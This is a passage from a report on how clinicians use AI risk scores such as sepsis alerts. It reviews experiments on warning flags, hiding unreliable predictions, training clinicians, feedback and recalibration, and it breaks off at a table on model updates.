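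The result may not carry over fully to risk scores, because DiSorbo and colleagues treated the AI's error as a bias that people could correct by adjusting further. Clinicians who see a flag often don't know which way to adjust, as with the unreliability score for GRACE. At best, they can then give the score less weight, which helps only if their own judgment of the patient is reasonably good.

Endorsing a score might also lead clinicians to trust it more when it is wrong. In the 3% hospital from the earlier example, software that compares patients with the training population would endorse every score, although all of them are too high.

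The user study by Park and colleagues suggests that reassurance affects people strongly. They converted their measure of how unusual an input was into a "confidence score" from 0 to 100, scaled so that about 95% of familiar inputs would score 90 or more. They showed 192 members of the public on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, simulated results from health apps that tested for skin cancer, lung disease and Parkinson's disease. Each participant rated 24 results, half of them with a confidence score, on how much they trusted the result and whether they would base a medical decision on it.

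High confidence scores raised trust and low ones reduced it. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the maximum), the effect on trust was 0.48 for familiar inputs and 0.32 for unfamiliar ones. The effect on willingness to make a medical decision was smaller, at 0.18 overall.

None of these ratings had a right answer, so the study can't show that anyone made better decisions. Participants could also see or hear the input, and a photograph of a face in a skin-cancer app looks wrong even without a score. Park and colleagues suggest giving inputs random confidence scores to separate the effect of the score from that of the input. They deliberately recruited consumers, who collect their own data with such apps. A clinician reading a chart is in a different position.

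A general reminder that AI systems make mistakes is easier to add than a flag because it needs no detector. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such reminders in three experiments with 616 people. Participants classified images of invented tissue samples for an invented disease. Most had advice from a fictitious AI system that repeatedly made the same type of error, and everyone then classified 25 more samples without advice.

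In the first experiment, people were less inclined to follow wrong advice when the instructions emphasised that the system was wrong 20% of the time than when they emphasised that it was right 80% of the time. In the second, a general warning about errors and biases made people less likely to repeat the system's characteristic error when they later worked alone. In the third, people given both the advice and the warning still made more errors than people given no advice. The warning reduced the harm from bad advice but did not eliminate it, which is a reason to consider hiding the advice.

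### The model's record on similar cases

Clinicians need to know how often the score is wrong for unusual patients, and a warning that a patient is unusual doesn't give them that information. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends that clinical software show physicians how the system performed on earlier cases resembling the current one. The recommendation draws on an experiment in which 272 American adults judged incomes, not patients. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment in full.

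Participants read profiles of Californians, listing details such as age, education and weekly working hours, and decided whether each person earned more than $80,000. Four groups had help from a model that was right 80% of the time, and a fifth group had none. Participants did 10 practice cases and then 40 that counted towards a bonus. The model was wrong on 8 of those 40. After every case, participants learned whether they had been right.

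Behzad and colleagues produced the record on similar cases by training a second model, a decision tree, to predict where the first one made mistakes. The tree sorts people into groups using a series of questions about them. For each profile, the screen showed the first model's accuracy in that person's group (for example, 82.5%) next to its overall accuracy of 80%.

Four of the model's eight errors were shown with a low figure for confidence or past accuracy, which correctly warned participants, and the other four with a misleadingly high figure. The table shows how each display changed the odds that participants followed the model, compared with the prediction alone.

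| Display | Correct answers | Odds of following when the model was right | When it was wrong and the figure was low | When it was wrong and the figure was high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | | |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With overall accuracy | 79.6% | × 1.3 | × 1.4* | × 1.3* |
| With the model's confidence | 82.5% | × 2.1 | × 0.6 | × 2.8 |
| With accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | × 2.2 | × 0.6 | × 1.9 |

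(* This difference could be due to chance. Participants who saw only the overall accuracy did not see the other figures, but they judged the same cases.)

Participants followed the model more when the case-specific figure was high and less when it was low, and they answered more cases correctly than people without AI. But a misleadingly high figure made them more likely to follow a wrong prediction than if they had seen no figure.

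Gurney and colleagues conclude that the record on similar cases helped and that it was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The results support the first claim, but the model's ordinary confidence helped at least as much. The evidence for the second claim is much weaker. The record on similar cases raised the odds of following confident errors by a factor of 1.9, compared with 2.8 for the model's confidence, but the difference between those two groups could be due to chance. Behzad and colleagues also recruited the group without AI separately from the other four, so differences between the participants could explain part of that group's lower score.

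A model's accuracy on similar patients is harder to report for an out-of-range patient, because the data may include few or no similar patients. A decision tree still puts every patient in some group. If its highest age cutoff is 70, a 97-year-old gets the accuracy figure for a group that may consist almost entirely of people in their seventies. The clinician would then see a reassuring number when a warning was needed. Software could avoid this by reporting how many similar patients the figure is based on and showing no figure when there are too few.

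The record is more promising for patient groups that are common at the hospital but for whom the model performed badly in testing. If a hospital has followed 1,835 South Asian patients and knows how many had heart attacks, it can show the observed risk on the screen. Those figures would have to come from patients the model was not trained on, because a model usually looks more accurate on its own training records. In Behzad and colleagues' experiment, the income model was right 90% of the time on its training records and 80% of the time on new ones.

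Telling participants the model's overall accuracy made no detectable difference in the income experiment, perhaps because the model was slightly better than they were and most of them could safely follow it. Stating accuracy can help when a model is poor. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying. When they had a poor AI adviser and didn't know its accuracy, they did worse than they could alone, but telling them its accuracy brought them back to their own level. A good adviser helped whether or not they knew its accuracy. By analogy, when a population shift affects a whole hospital, a single announcement that a score has become unreliable may be enough, though it would only bring clinicians back to their unaided judgment.

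### Hiding wrong predictions from clinicians

Selective prediction hides a score from the clinician when the software rates it unreliable, instead of showing it with a warning. Its supporters usually assume that clinicians will then decide as they would without the model. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Most were attending physicians in hospital medicine, and about a quarter were physician assistants or nurse practitioners.

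The researchers used 45 written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, the same condition as in their 2023 experiment with a deliberately biased model. For each case, clinicians saw the history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were each to be contributing. They also chose whether to give antibiotics, diuretics, steroids or none of these. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions, so a model could be right about one and wrong about another.

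Every clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. One group of 125 saw all of the model's predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of only the bad predictions. Before the AI cases, everyone in the second group had to answer a question correctly to show they understood that the message gave no information about the condition.

The researchers picked 28 of the model's 135 predictions to hide by hand, rather than using a detector. Those 28 were right only 10% of the time on average, while the other 107 were right 91% of the time. The experiment therefore tested how clinicians respond when nearly all the hidden predictions are wrong.

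The table covers only the conditions for which the model's prediction was bad.

| | No AI | Bad prediction shown | Bad prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56%* | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53%* | 58% |
| Missed, among patients with the condition | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Wrongly diagnosed, among patients without it | 27% | 43%* | 21% |
| Treated without need, among patients without it | 38% | 53%* | 40% |

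(* Statistically significant difference from no AI.)

Showing clinicians bad predictions lowered their diagnostic accuracy by 10 percentage points, to 56%. When the predictions were hidden, accuracy was 64%, which is 2 points below the level without AI, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Jabbour and colleagues compared each AI group with the cases judged without AI, but did not test whether the difference between the two AI groups was significant.

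The type of error changed, which overall accuracy does not show. Clinicians missed 46% of the conditions that were present when the prediction was hidden, compared with 39% without AI, a relative increase of 18% that was not statistically significant. Missed treatments rose by 35%, which was significant.

Whether hiding is an improvement depends partly on how bad it is to miss a condition. Take 100 patients of whom half have the condition, which is close to the mix in the experiment:

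| Per 100 patients | No AI | Bad prediction shown | Bad prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed diagnoses | 19.5 | 22 | 23 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 13.5 | 21.5 | 10.5 |

Compared with showing the bad prediction, hiding it causes one more missed diagnosis and prevents 11 wrong ones. Most clinicians would probably accept that trade-off, unless missing the condition could be quickly fatal. Compared with having no AI, hiding the prediction causes 3.5 more missed diagnoses and prevents three wrong ones, which is a bad trade-off for a disease like sepsis, where delay is dangerous. These figures are rough because several of the differences behind them could be due to chance.

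Jabbour and colleagues suggest three explanations for the missed conditions. Clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the question they had answered. They may have thought more about the conditions with visible predictions, because those came to mind more easily. Or the message may have made the case seem harder and led them to think more slowly and analytically, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. Clinicians did rate the cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale) than without AI (1.17).

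The pattern of errors fits the first two explanations better. Clinicians missed more conditions but also diagnosed fewer that weren't there, so they seem to have answered "yes" less often whether or not the patient had the condition. Clinicians who took a withheld score to mean "no" would do this. Slower thinking doesn't obviously explain the drop in wrong diagnoses.

All the clinicians judged the three cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could have changed their later answers. Physician assistants and nurse practitioners seemed to depend on the predictions more than physicians did. With bad predictions, their accuracy fell from 72% to 51% and physicians' fell from 65% to 59%, but the study was too small to test the difference.

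Among the experiments on flags and hidden predictions, this is the most relevant to risk scores, because its participants treat such patients at work and saw numerical predictions. It still differs from using a sepsis score in two ways. The clinicians identified a present condition instead of estimating a future risk, and they saw some predictions while others were hidden. If hiding a prediction misleads clinicians mainly because they can still see others, hiding a lone score may do less harm. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people looked for animals in photographs and saw either the AI's whole answer or none of it, and hiding the answer reduced the damage from wrong advice. But many hospital screens show several scores for the same patient, and hiding one would look much like the display in the clinicians' experiment.

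Software can also hide part of a score. In a randomised experiment by Hoong, loan specialists made better decisions with a coarser version of an AI risk score, split at a threshold derived from theory, than with either the full score or no score. A hospital could show only whether a patient's risk is above or below 20%. Few of the other experiments tested professionals using a true risk score, as this one did. However, a coarse score is no more reliable than a precise one for a patient unlike those the model was trained on.

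### When hiding works better than showing

The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment had a near-perfect filter. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) tested filters that a hospital could build, but with simulated clinicians. The study used emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and from a Boston hospital whose records make up the MIMIC-IV database.

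1. A model made one of two predictions. At triage, it predicted whether the patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. At discharge, it predicted whether the patient would return to the emergency department within 30 days.
2. A second model, the auditor, predicted where the first was likely to be wrong or uncertain. The software hid those predictions.
3. The simulated clinician started from the decision in the patient's real record and changed it only if a visible prediction was more serious than that decision.
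4. The clinician always made the change for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint. For everyone else, the clinician did so 20% of the time.

The last two rules reflect published findings that clinicians accept alerts more readily for older and sicker patients, and that legal concerns make them reluctant to dismiss a warning. The table gives the AUC for each arrangement, with the best of three auditors in the last column.

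| Task | Clinician alone | Model alone | Clinician sees all predictions | Clinician sees filtered predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

At triage, the model performed better than the clinicians, so a filter that hid some of its predictions withheld useful advice. At discharge, seeing every prediction lowered the performance of clinicians, who did better on their own, to about the model's level. The filter prevented nearly all of that loss, but the hospital could have prevented it more simply by not using the model. Compared with clinicians alone, performance with the filter was 0.009 better at Vanderbilt and 0.010 worse in Boston.

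Given this result, a hospital could reasonably show the score when it outperforms clinicians on the patients in question and hide it when clinicians do better. This rule simplifies the earlier weighting formula by setting the score's weight to one or zero. To apply it, hospitals would have to measure how well clinicians judge out-of-range patients without the score, which they seldom do.

Brown and colleagues also asked whether hiding predictions would be unfair to some groups of patients. An auditor might learn that a model is less accurate for a minority and hide most of that group's predictions, so that only other patients benefit. To check this, they measured how far the decisions' error rates differed between groups:

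unfairness = ½ × |difference in the share of sick patients caught| + ½ × |difference in the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged|

If the decisions catch 80% of sick white patients and 70% of other sick patients, and wrongly flag 10% of healthy white patients and 14% of other healthy patients, the measure is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.04 = 0.07, where 0 is perfectly equal. Brown and colleagues calculated it by race, age (under 50 or older) and sex, and added the three results.

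With the realistic models, filtered predictions often led to fairer decisions than unfiltered ones. Where the model outperformed the clinicians, filtering led to better decisions than clinicians made alone, and those decisions were no less fair. Where the clinicians outperformed the model, their own decisions were at least as fair as the filtered ones, and sometimes fairer. Auditors designed to detect uncertainty rather than likely errors most often gave the fairest results. However, a combined total can hide a worse result for one group, and the study did not test a model with a strong built-in bias against a group.

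The simulation also assumes that clinicians decide as if the model didn't exist when its prediction is hidden. Jabbour and colleagues had tested this assumption, and real clinicians missed more treatments in that situation. The simulation tested the auditors on patients from the same hospital and period as their training data, so the results don't cover a population shift. Brown and colleagues warn that an auditor nobody updates could stop detecting errors when the patients change. By then, clinicians may have learned to trust the predictions they still see.

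### How many flags would be needless?

Real detectors also flag ordinary patients. In the earlier example, where one patient in 500 was out of range, only 3.5% of the flags were right. The general formula is

share of flags that are right = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where p is the share of patients who are out of range, s is the share of those patients the detector catches, and f is the share of other patients it flags by mistake.

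That example assumed the detector would catch 90% of out-of-range patients, which is optimistic. When Park and colleagues gave their skin-cancer model images of skin lesions from a different collection, the best of three detectors caught 26% of them at a false-flag rate of 5%. The table uses both catch rates with the same false-flag rate.

| Patients out of range | Needless flags per 1,000 patients | Flags that are right, if the detector catches 90% | Flags that are right, if it catches 26% |
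|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 50 | 3.5% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 15% | 5% |
| 1 in 20 | 48 | 49% | 21% |
| 1 in 5 | 40 | 82% | 57% |

Flags are mostly right only when out-of-range patients are common, and by then the hospital's patient population has shifted and it should probably update the model. When such patients are rare, even a stricter cut-off can leave most flags wrong. If one patient in 500 were out of range, a detector that wrongly flagged only 0.5% of ordinary patients and still caught half of the out-of-range ones would be wrong in five flags out of six.

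In the clinicians' experiment, diagnostic accuracy was about 8 percentage points higher when a bad prediction was hidden than when it was visible (64% against 56%). Seeing a good prediction raised accuracy by about 5 points (from 80% to 85%), and a clinician would presumably lose that gain if the software hid the prediction by mistake. As a rough estimate, then, using a flag to hide predictions raises overall accuracy only if more than 5 in 13 (38%) of the hidden predictions are bad.

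At a false-flag rate of 5%, a detector that catches 90% of out-of-range patients reaches that level only if at least one patient in 30 is out of range, and one that catches 26% needs about one in nine. Even these figures depend on predictions for out-of-range patients being as bad as the ones Jabbour and colleagues picked by hand, and many would be better. When out-of-range patients are rare, hiding the score whenever an ordinary detector flags a patient would probably make decisions slightly worse on average.

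Wrongly flagging a patient does less harm than wrongly withholding the score, since the clinician can still use the score, but needless flags take up staff attention. In a 20-bed unit where the software checks every patient hourly and wrongly flags 5% of the checks, staff would see one needless flag an hour, or 24 a day. If the unit admits five patients a day and one in 500 falls outside the model's training range, staff would see around 2,400 needless flags in the 100 days or so it takes for one such patient to arrive.

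Clinicians who see many needless alerts tend to dismiss them unread, a habit called alert fatigue. Few would keep reading these flags if they appeared too often, and the habit may spread to the sepsis alerts on the same screen. None of the experiments could measure alert fatigue for this sort of flag. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, each clinician judged only three cases with bad predictions, too few for the message to become tiresome.

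Checking each patient once per stay is the simplest way to reduce needless flags, and would cut them from 2,400 to about 25. But a patient may become unusual after admission, so a second check is sensible when important new results arrive. Software could also flag only scores near the threshold for action, where a modest error would change the decision. A very low score may still be badly wrong for an out-of-range patient, so the software should always show a message when a patient is clearly outside the model's limits, such as a child scored with an adult model.

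### What the message should tell the clinician

"The model defers to you" makes clear who has to decide, but gives the clinician nothing to do. If some clinicians took the message for a "no", a better one would rule out that reading and ask for an assessment of the condition. For example:

*No sepsis score. This patient is on a treatment that was rare among the patients used to build the score. The risk may be high or low. Assess for sepsis now, as you would without a score.*

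The message should give the reason, because the reason affects what the clinician should do next. If the problem is a weight entered as 700 kg, someone has to correct the entry, and the software can then calculate the score as usual. If the results are complete and accurate but unusual, a senior colleague's opinion may be more useful than further tests.

If the hospital knows the direction and size of the error, it should show the corrected risk without a warning. A doctor in the 3% hospital can act on "11%" immediately, but would have to work out the corrected risk before acting on "scores of 30% are too high here". If the message has to include a general error rate, the tissue experiments suggest giving the share of predictions that are wrong instead of the share that are right.

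No experiment has compared messages like these among clinicians using a risk score. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that formal training might prevent the missed diagnoses by ensuring that clinicians still consider a condition when the model withholds its prediction. But their participants missed diagnoses even though they had answered a question on nearly the same point a few minutes earlier, so a reminder in every message may work better than one explanation at the start.

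## Does teaching clinicians where a score fails improve decisions?

Unlike a flag, teaching happens before the patient arrives. It puts nothing on the screen and needs no detector, but clinicians have to remember the lesson when an unusual patient turns up, perhaps months later. Hospitals can choose among several kinds of teaching, which should change different things:

| Teaching | What clinicians get | What it should change |
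|---|---|---|
| General AI course | How models work and why they make mistakes | Knowledge, and perhaps general caution |
| Written label | A page about one model, including when not to use it | Knowledge of where that score applies |
| Worked cases | Practice on cases that one model gets right or wrong | The ability to tell good advice from bad |
| Feedback | The clinician's own accuracy, with and without the model | The overall weight the clinician gives the model |

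Most of the evidence comes from online participants judging hotel reviews or images. The studies of doctors tested diagnosis, not risk scores.

### Trusting less, or trusting better

A clinician who becomes more cautious will reject more wrong scores, but also more correct ones. To show that teaching improves judgment, a study has to measure both how often clinicians follow correct scores and how often they follow wrong ones. The difference between these two rates is a simple measure of discernment.

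*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared, in an experiment, a display of an AI system's overall advice with one that also broke the advice down by type of data and explained it. The AI was right in 75% of trials.

| | Overall advice only | With breakdown and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Made the right choice to follow or override | 61.8% | 66.9% |

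The last row rose because people followed the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. The gap between the first two rows barely changed, from 11.6 to 12.8 points. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right half the time, the richer display would have raised the last row only from 55.8% to 56.4%. With an AI that was right a quarter of the time, the display would have lowered that row from 49.8% to 45.9%.

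Training that only makes clinicians more cautious will look successful in a study full of patients for whom the model is wrong, and harmful in a study of ordinary patients.

### General courses

Courses can raise knowledge. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned about language models by playing the part of one being trained. They scored 55.2 on an AI-literacy scale, against 51.4 for a comparison group, and gained most on understanding data. The study's purpose was to examine persuasion by AI, but the two groups did not differ detectably on the items about recognising such persuasion and its influence.

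Knowledge of machine learning does not seem to protect people from bad advice either. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), 175 adults compared the sizes of crowds and matched similar-looking animals with a model's help. Even those who knew a lot about machine learning trusted wrong recommendations on tasks that people mostly got right. The study compared people with different levels of existing knowledge and did not test a course, but it gives little reason to expect much from a few hours of theory.

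The trials of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan can't show whether training improves decisions, because every doctor in them was trained. In one, planned for 44 doctors, errors in ChatGPT's recommendations misled doctors despite their training. According to its registry entry, Veeva's *automation bias in physician llm diagnostic reasoning*, participants had to have completed a structured course on language models. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a similar trial, which trained all 60 of its doctors and tested whether access to a language model improved their reasoning.

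Neither trial can therefore show what effect the training had. Untrained doctors might have done much worse with the wrong advice, or exactly the same. To measure that effect, a trial would need to assign doctors at random to training or no training, then give both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice.

Another trial from Pakistan will test whether short prompts help. Researchers at Lahore University of Management Sciences plan to enrol 50 participants and were still recruiting in March 2026. Doctors will learn how accurate the language model usually is, then see a colour-coded signal of confidence for each case. Because the signal appears at the moment of decision, it is more like a flag on the case than a training course.

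### A lesson on unfamiliar data

Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions*, tested short lessons about the risk that models do badly on cases unlike their training data. The participants were lay people, who then made decisions with a model's help on cases both like and unlike those it was trained on. Chiang and Yin randomly varied whether people got a tutorial, whether it was interactive, and whether it covered machine learning in general or the particular model.

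People who were good at the task on their own over-relied on the model less often after an interactive tutorial about that particular model. For people who were poor at the task, no tutorial changed how much they relied on it.

This fits the earlier weighting formula, since learning that a model is weak on unfamiliar cases helps only people who have something better to use instead. If the same is true of clinicians, teaching them where a sepsis score fails would most help those who can judge sepsis well without it, and would do little for a newly qualified doctor on a night shift. But these participants were not professionals, and they applied what they learned immediately.

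### A label for one model

A written label is the simplest way to teach staff about a particular score. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a one-page "Model Facts" label, based on food and drug labelling. It covers how the model calculates risk, how well it performed and in which patients, how to use it, and when not to.

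The idea came from a planning meeting. A team had built a model to predict at admission whether a patient would die in hospital, so that staff could discuss the aims of care early and bring in palliative specialists. Someone there asked whether the score could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

Sendak and colleagues describe an older pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death because doctors had been sending such patients to intensive care, where they did well. A doctor who used the low score as a reason to withhold intensive care would remove the treatment that had made the score low. Software that looks for unusual patients would not catch this mistake, because the model's training records included patients with asthma, but a sentence on the model's label might prevent it.

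The example label, for a sepsis model, warns clinicians not to use the model in settings where no one has evaluated it, after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. It also warns them not to let the model assign treatment automatically. The label must include local results, and each hospital that adopts the model needs its own version of the label.

Sendak and colleagues didn't test whether the label changes decisions. They wrote that it needed rigorous evaluation and was not ready for immediate use, and no trial with clinicians seems to have followed. They point out that similar boxes for drugs did well in several randomised trials. However, a patient or doctor choosing a drug has time to read the box, while a nurse responding to a sepsis alert probably won't look for the label. For limits that software can check, such as the type of ward, switching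 the score off where it doesn't apply would be safer than relying on staff to remember the warning.

Telling people where a model fails can improve their decisions when the information is specific. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people how an AI performed on particular subgroups of cases. Their 225 participants judged fake reviews, satellite images and birds. The descriptions could raise accuracy by helping people spot the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it performed well. People could therefore become more selective about when to rely on the AI, rather than more cautious overall, though these tasks were far from medicine.

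### Practising on the model's mistakes

People may remember a failure better if they catch it themselves than if they read about it. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. For each review, participants answered, saw the AI's advice with the words that influenced it highlighted, and then gave a final answer. They judged two batches of 10 reviews, and the AI was right on eight in each.

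Between the batches, 177 of them "debugged" the AI on eight further reviews. They decided whether its advice was right, corrected any highlighting they thought was misleading, and then learned what they had missed. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews in the usual way, without feedback.

| Participants who debugged the AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 67% | 63% |
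| Switched to the AI when it was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

After the exercise, people used good advice less often and were no better at resisting bad advice. Use of good advice fell most, from 43% to 29%, among those who saw the AI's worst failures first, although the order of the exercises made no statistically significant difference.

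Debugging may not be the only reason for the decline. He and colleagues compared the change between batches across all the groups, including the one that had not debugged anything, and found no significant difference. Participants took an average of 51 minutes to complete a study designed for 30, so some may have been tired. The experiment is good evidence that the exercise did not help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

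The choice of practice cases may explain the disappointing result. The AI was wrong on half of the debugging reviews but on only a fifth of the others. Participants underrated the AI from the start, guessing that it had been right on about six reviews in 10, and then spent about 15 minutes looking at its mistakes.

*Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2022) presents an algorithm that picks a small set of cases to show where an AI is strong or weak. Crowdworkers went through these cases before answering questions with the AI's help. Performance improved among those who drew the right lessons from the examples. This is encouraging, but those people were probably more able or more attentive to begin with, which would make the teaching look more effective than it was.

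*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) used tutorials built from a model's own rules and examples to teach people to recognise fake hotel reviews. People's accuracy rose only to about 60%, well below the model's, and the tutorials did not lead them to trust its predictions appropriately. Tutorials based on a simple model were more useful than those based on a complex one, which is encouraging because many risk scores are simple weighted sums. All the test reviews resembled the training data, so the study did not test the paper's suggestion that people might be better at correcting a model's errors on unfamiliar cases.

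A hospital that taught clinicians where a risk score fails would need to include practice patients for whom the score was right as well as some for whom it was wrong. It should also tell staff the real error rate, because eight carefully chosen failures can easily make a decent score look useless.

### Eight radiologists and their results

Feedback on clinicians' own work avoids that problem because it shows how the model does on ordinary cases. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such feedback with eight radiologists in the United States, Turkey and Italy who were checking MRI scans for prostate cancer. Each radiologist read 75 scans, first alone and then with the AI's prediction and its outline of any suspicious area. Biopsy results determined the correct answers.

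At least 30 days later, the radiologists saw a page showing their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy, and the accuracy they and the AI had achieved together. They had to answer a question about the page before continuing. They then read 100 scans, 50 of them from the first session, with the AI's verdict visible from the start.

| On the same 50 scans | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 62.5% |
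| Radiologists with AI, before feedback | 65.7% |
| Radiologists with AI, after feedback | 64.7% |
| AI alone | 70.0% |

The radiologists would still have done better by copying the AI. The study also can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of seeing the AI's output first, because no group had one change without the other. Seeing the output first tends to make people follow it more.

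In the first session, the radiologists showed some ability to tell when the AI was right, but they deferred to it too rarely. Across their 600 readings, they initially disagreed with the AI 181 times, and the AI was right in 109 of those cases (60%). They changed their minds only 37 times. The AI was right in 78% of the cases where they changed their minds and 56% of the cases where they didn't.

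The feedback may have failed to persuade the radiologists because it was weak evidence that the AI was more accurate than they were. An average radiologist had disagreed with the AI on about 23 scans, and the AI had been right on about 14. If the two were equally likely to be right when they disagreed, the AI would do at least that well about 20% of the time, so a radiologist could reasonably attribute its lead to luck. After the second session, the radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at 2.1 out of 5, down from 2.4 after the first, and their trust in it had fallen from 3 to 2.5. With only eight radiologists, these ratings show little more than that confidence in the AI did not rise sharply.

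Overall figures also don't show where a model fails. The radiologists complained that the AI did badly on growths in the transition zone (the inner part of the prostate) and on poor-quality images. A page showing the AI's accuracy for each zone could have confirmed or corrected those impressions. Each radiologist had seen too few cases for personal figures to be reliable, so Chen and colleagues would have had to pool the results from all eight.

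Clinicians using risk scores have even less evidence of where a score fails. If one patient in 500 falls outside the range of a score's training data, a doctor who sees 2,000 patients a year will see about four such patients. Personal feedback might show this doctor that the score generally overestimates risk, but it could not reveal a weakness that affects only those four.

### Correcting a heart-risk score by hand

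Clinicians sometimes learn where a score fails from guidelines written for the whole profession. In *Lipid modification* (2008), NICE, which issues treatment guidance for the health service in England, told doctors to multiply the standard heart-risk estimate by 1.4 for South Asian men. This instruction is useful because it identifies the patients and gives the direction and size of the error, so a doctor can act on it without knowing any statistics.

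Its weakness is that one number has to fit everybody. The Californian records of South Asian patients described earlier show how this can go wrong, although they concern a different score and include women:

| Mean predicted risk | Multiplied by 1.4 | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 6.2% | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| 12.0% | 16.8% | 14.1% |
| 27.1% | 37.9% | 33.3% |

The multiplier would have corrected less than a quarter of the error in the lowest group and overshot in the two highest.

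American doctors got vaguer advice. The 2018 cholesterol guideline from the American cardiology bodies listed South Asian ancestry as a "risk-enhancing" factor, a reason to favour a statin when the decision was uncertain, but did not quantify the added risk. The advice applied mainly to patients with a predicted risk between 5% and 20%. Nearly two-thirds of the Californian patients were below 5%, where the underestimate was clearest, so a doctor who followed the guideline would have missed most of the people it should have helped.

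It is hard to tell how often doctors made such adjustments, because medical records usually include the score and the prescription but not the doctor's reasoning. In 2014 NICE replaced the multiplication by recommending QRISK2, a score that already accounts for ethnicity, so doctors no longer had to remember the correction.

### When caution costs more than it saves

The main objection to teaching clinicians about a score's failures is that they will trust it less for every patient, replacing over-reliance with under-reliance. The debugging experiment fits this worry, as does *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested three ways of discouraging blind trust in a language model, including a permanent disclaimer. The 400 participants solved logic problems and estimated quantities from pictures. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), all three methods reduced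 over-reliance in at least some versions of the experiment but generally failed to make reliance more appropriate. In some groups, people became more confident after relying on the model badly.

The prostate figures show how such teaching could make decisions worse. When the radiologists disagreed with the AI, the AI was right 60% of the time. Suppose a course leads them to keep their own answer in 100 disagreements where they would otherwise have accepted the AI's, but doesn't make them any better at choosing when to do so. They would gain 40 correct answers and lose 60.

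Suppose that five of those 100 disagreements concern out-of-range patients, for whom the AI is right only 30% of the time (an invented figure). The extra caution then produces a net gain of two correct answers among these five and a net loss of 19 among the other 95. The course improves decisions overall only if more than a third of the disagreements involve out-of-range patients.

General caution therefore makes sense when a shift has affected most of a hospital's patients, as Covid did at Michigan in 2020. It makes much less sense when only the occasional patient is unusual, because clinicians then need to know which patients to worry about.

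But teaching can also raise trust. In *Misplaced Trust*, four different kinds of information about the system all made people trust its recommendations more. It is hard to guess from a lesson's content whether it will raise or lower trust. Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft report on the company's own products, that measures against over-reliance can backfire and need testing with users. A small test would be enough for a hospital to catch the worst results. The hospital could give staff a dozen old cases before and after a lesson, including six where the score was right, and check whether they had merely become more suspicious of the score.

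### Forgetting, turnover and lessons that expire

None of these experiments shows how long the effects last. He and colleagues tested people within the hour. Chen and colleagues waited at least a month between sessions, but they showed the feedback at the start of the second session, so the radiologists had just seen it when they used it.

The share of trained staff also falls as people leave. If a hospital trains everyone once and a fifth of the staff are replaced each year, only about half of those on duty three years later will have had the lesson (0.8³ = 0.51). The problem is worse in teaching hospitals, because trainee doctors change wards every few months. Hospitals would have to include the lesson in every induction, where it would compete for time with topics such as fire safety and password security.

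Clinicians taught about an error can also keep correcting for it after it has been fixed. In the hospital where a score of 30% should read 11%, staff might learn to make that correction in their heads. If the hospital then fixes the score, a doctor who missed the announcement will keep making the correction. When a patient's true risk is 30%, the screen will correctly show 30%, but the doctor will read it as 11% and won't treat the patient, even though the risk is above the 20% threshold for treatment.

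## How well does updating the model restore its accuracy?

When a hospital corrects the score itself, clinicians don't have to remember to adjust it, and the correction applies to every patient from the day the hospital switches it on. The hospital can change as little as the alert threshold or as much as the whole model. Bigger changes fix more kinds of error, but they need more patient records and can introduce new errors.

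### From a new threshold to a new model

| Update | What changes | What it repairs | What the hospital has to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | The score at which staff act | Too many or too few alerts | One number |
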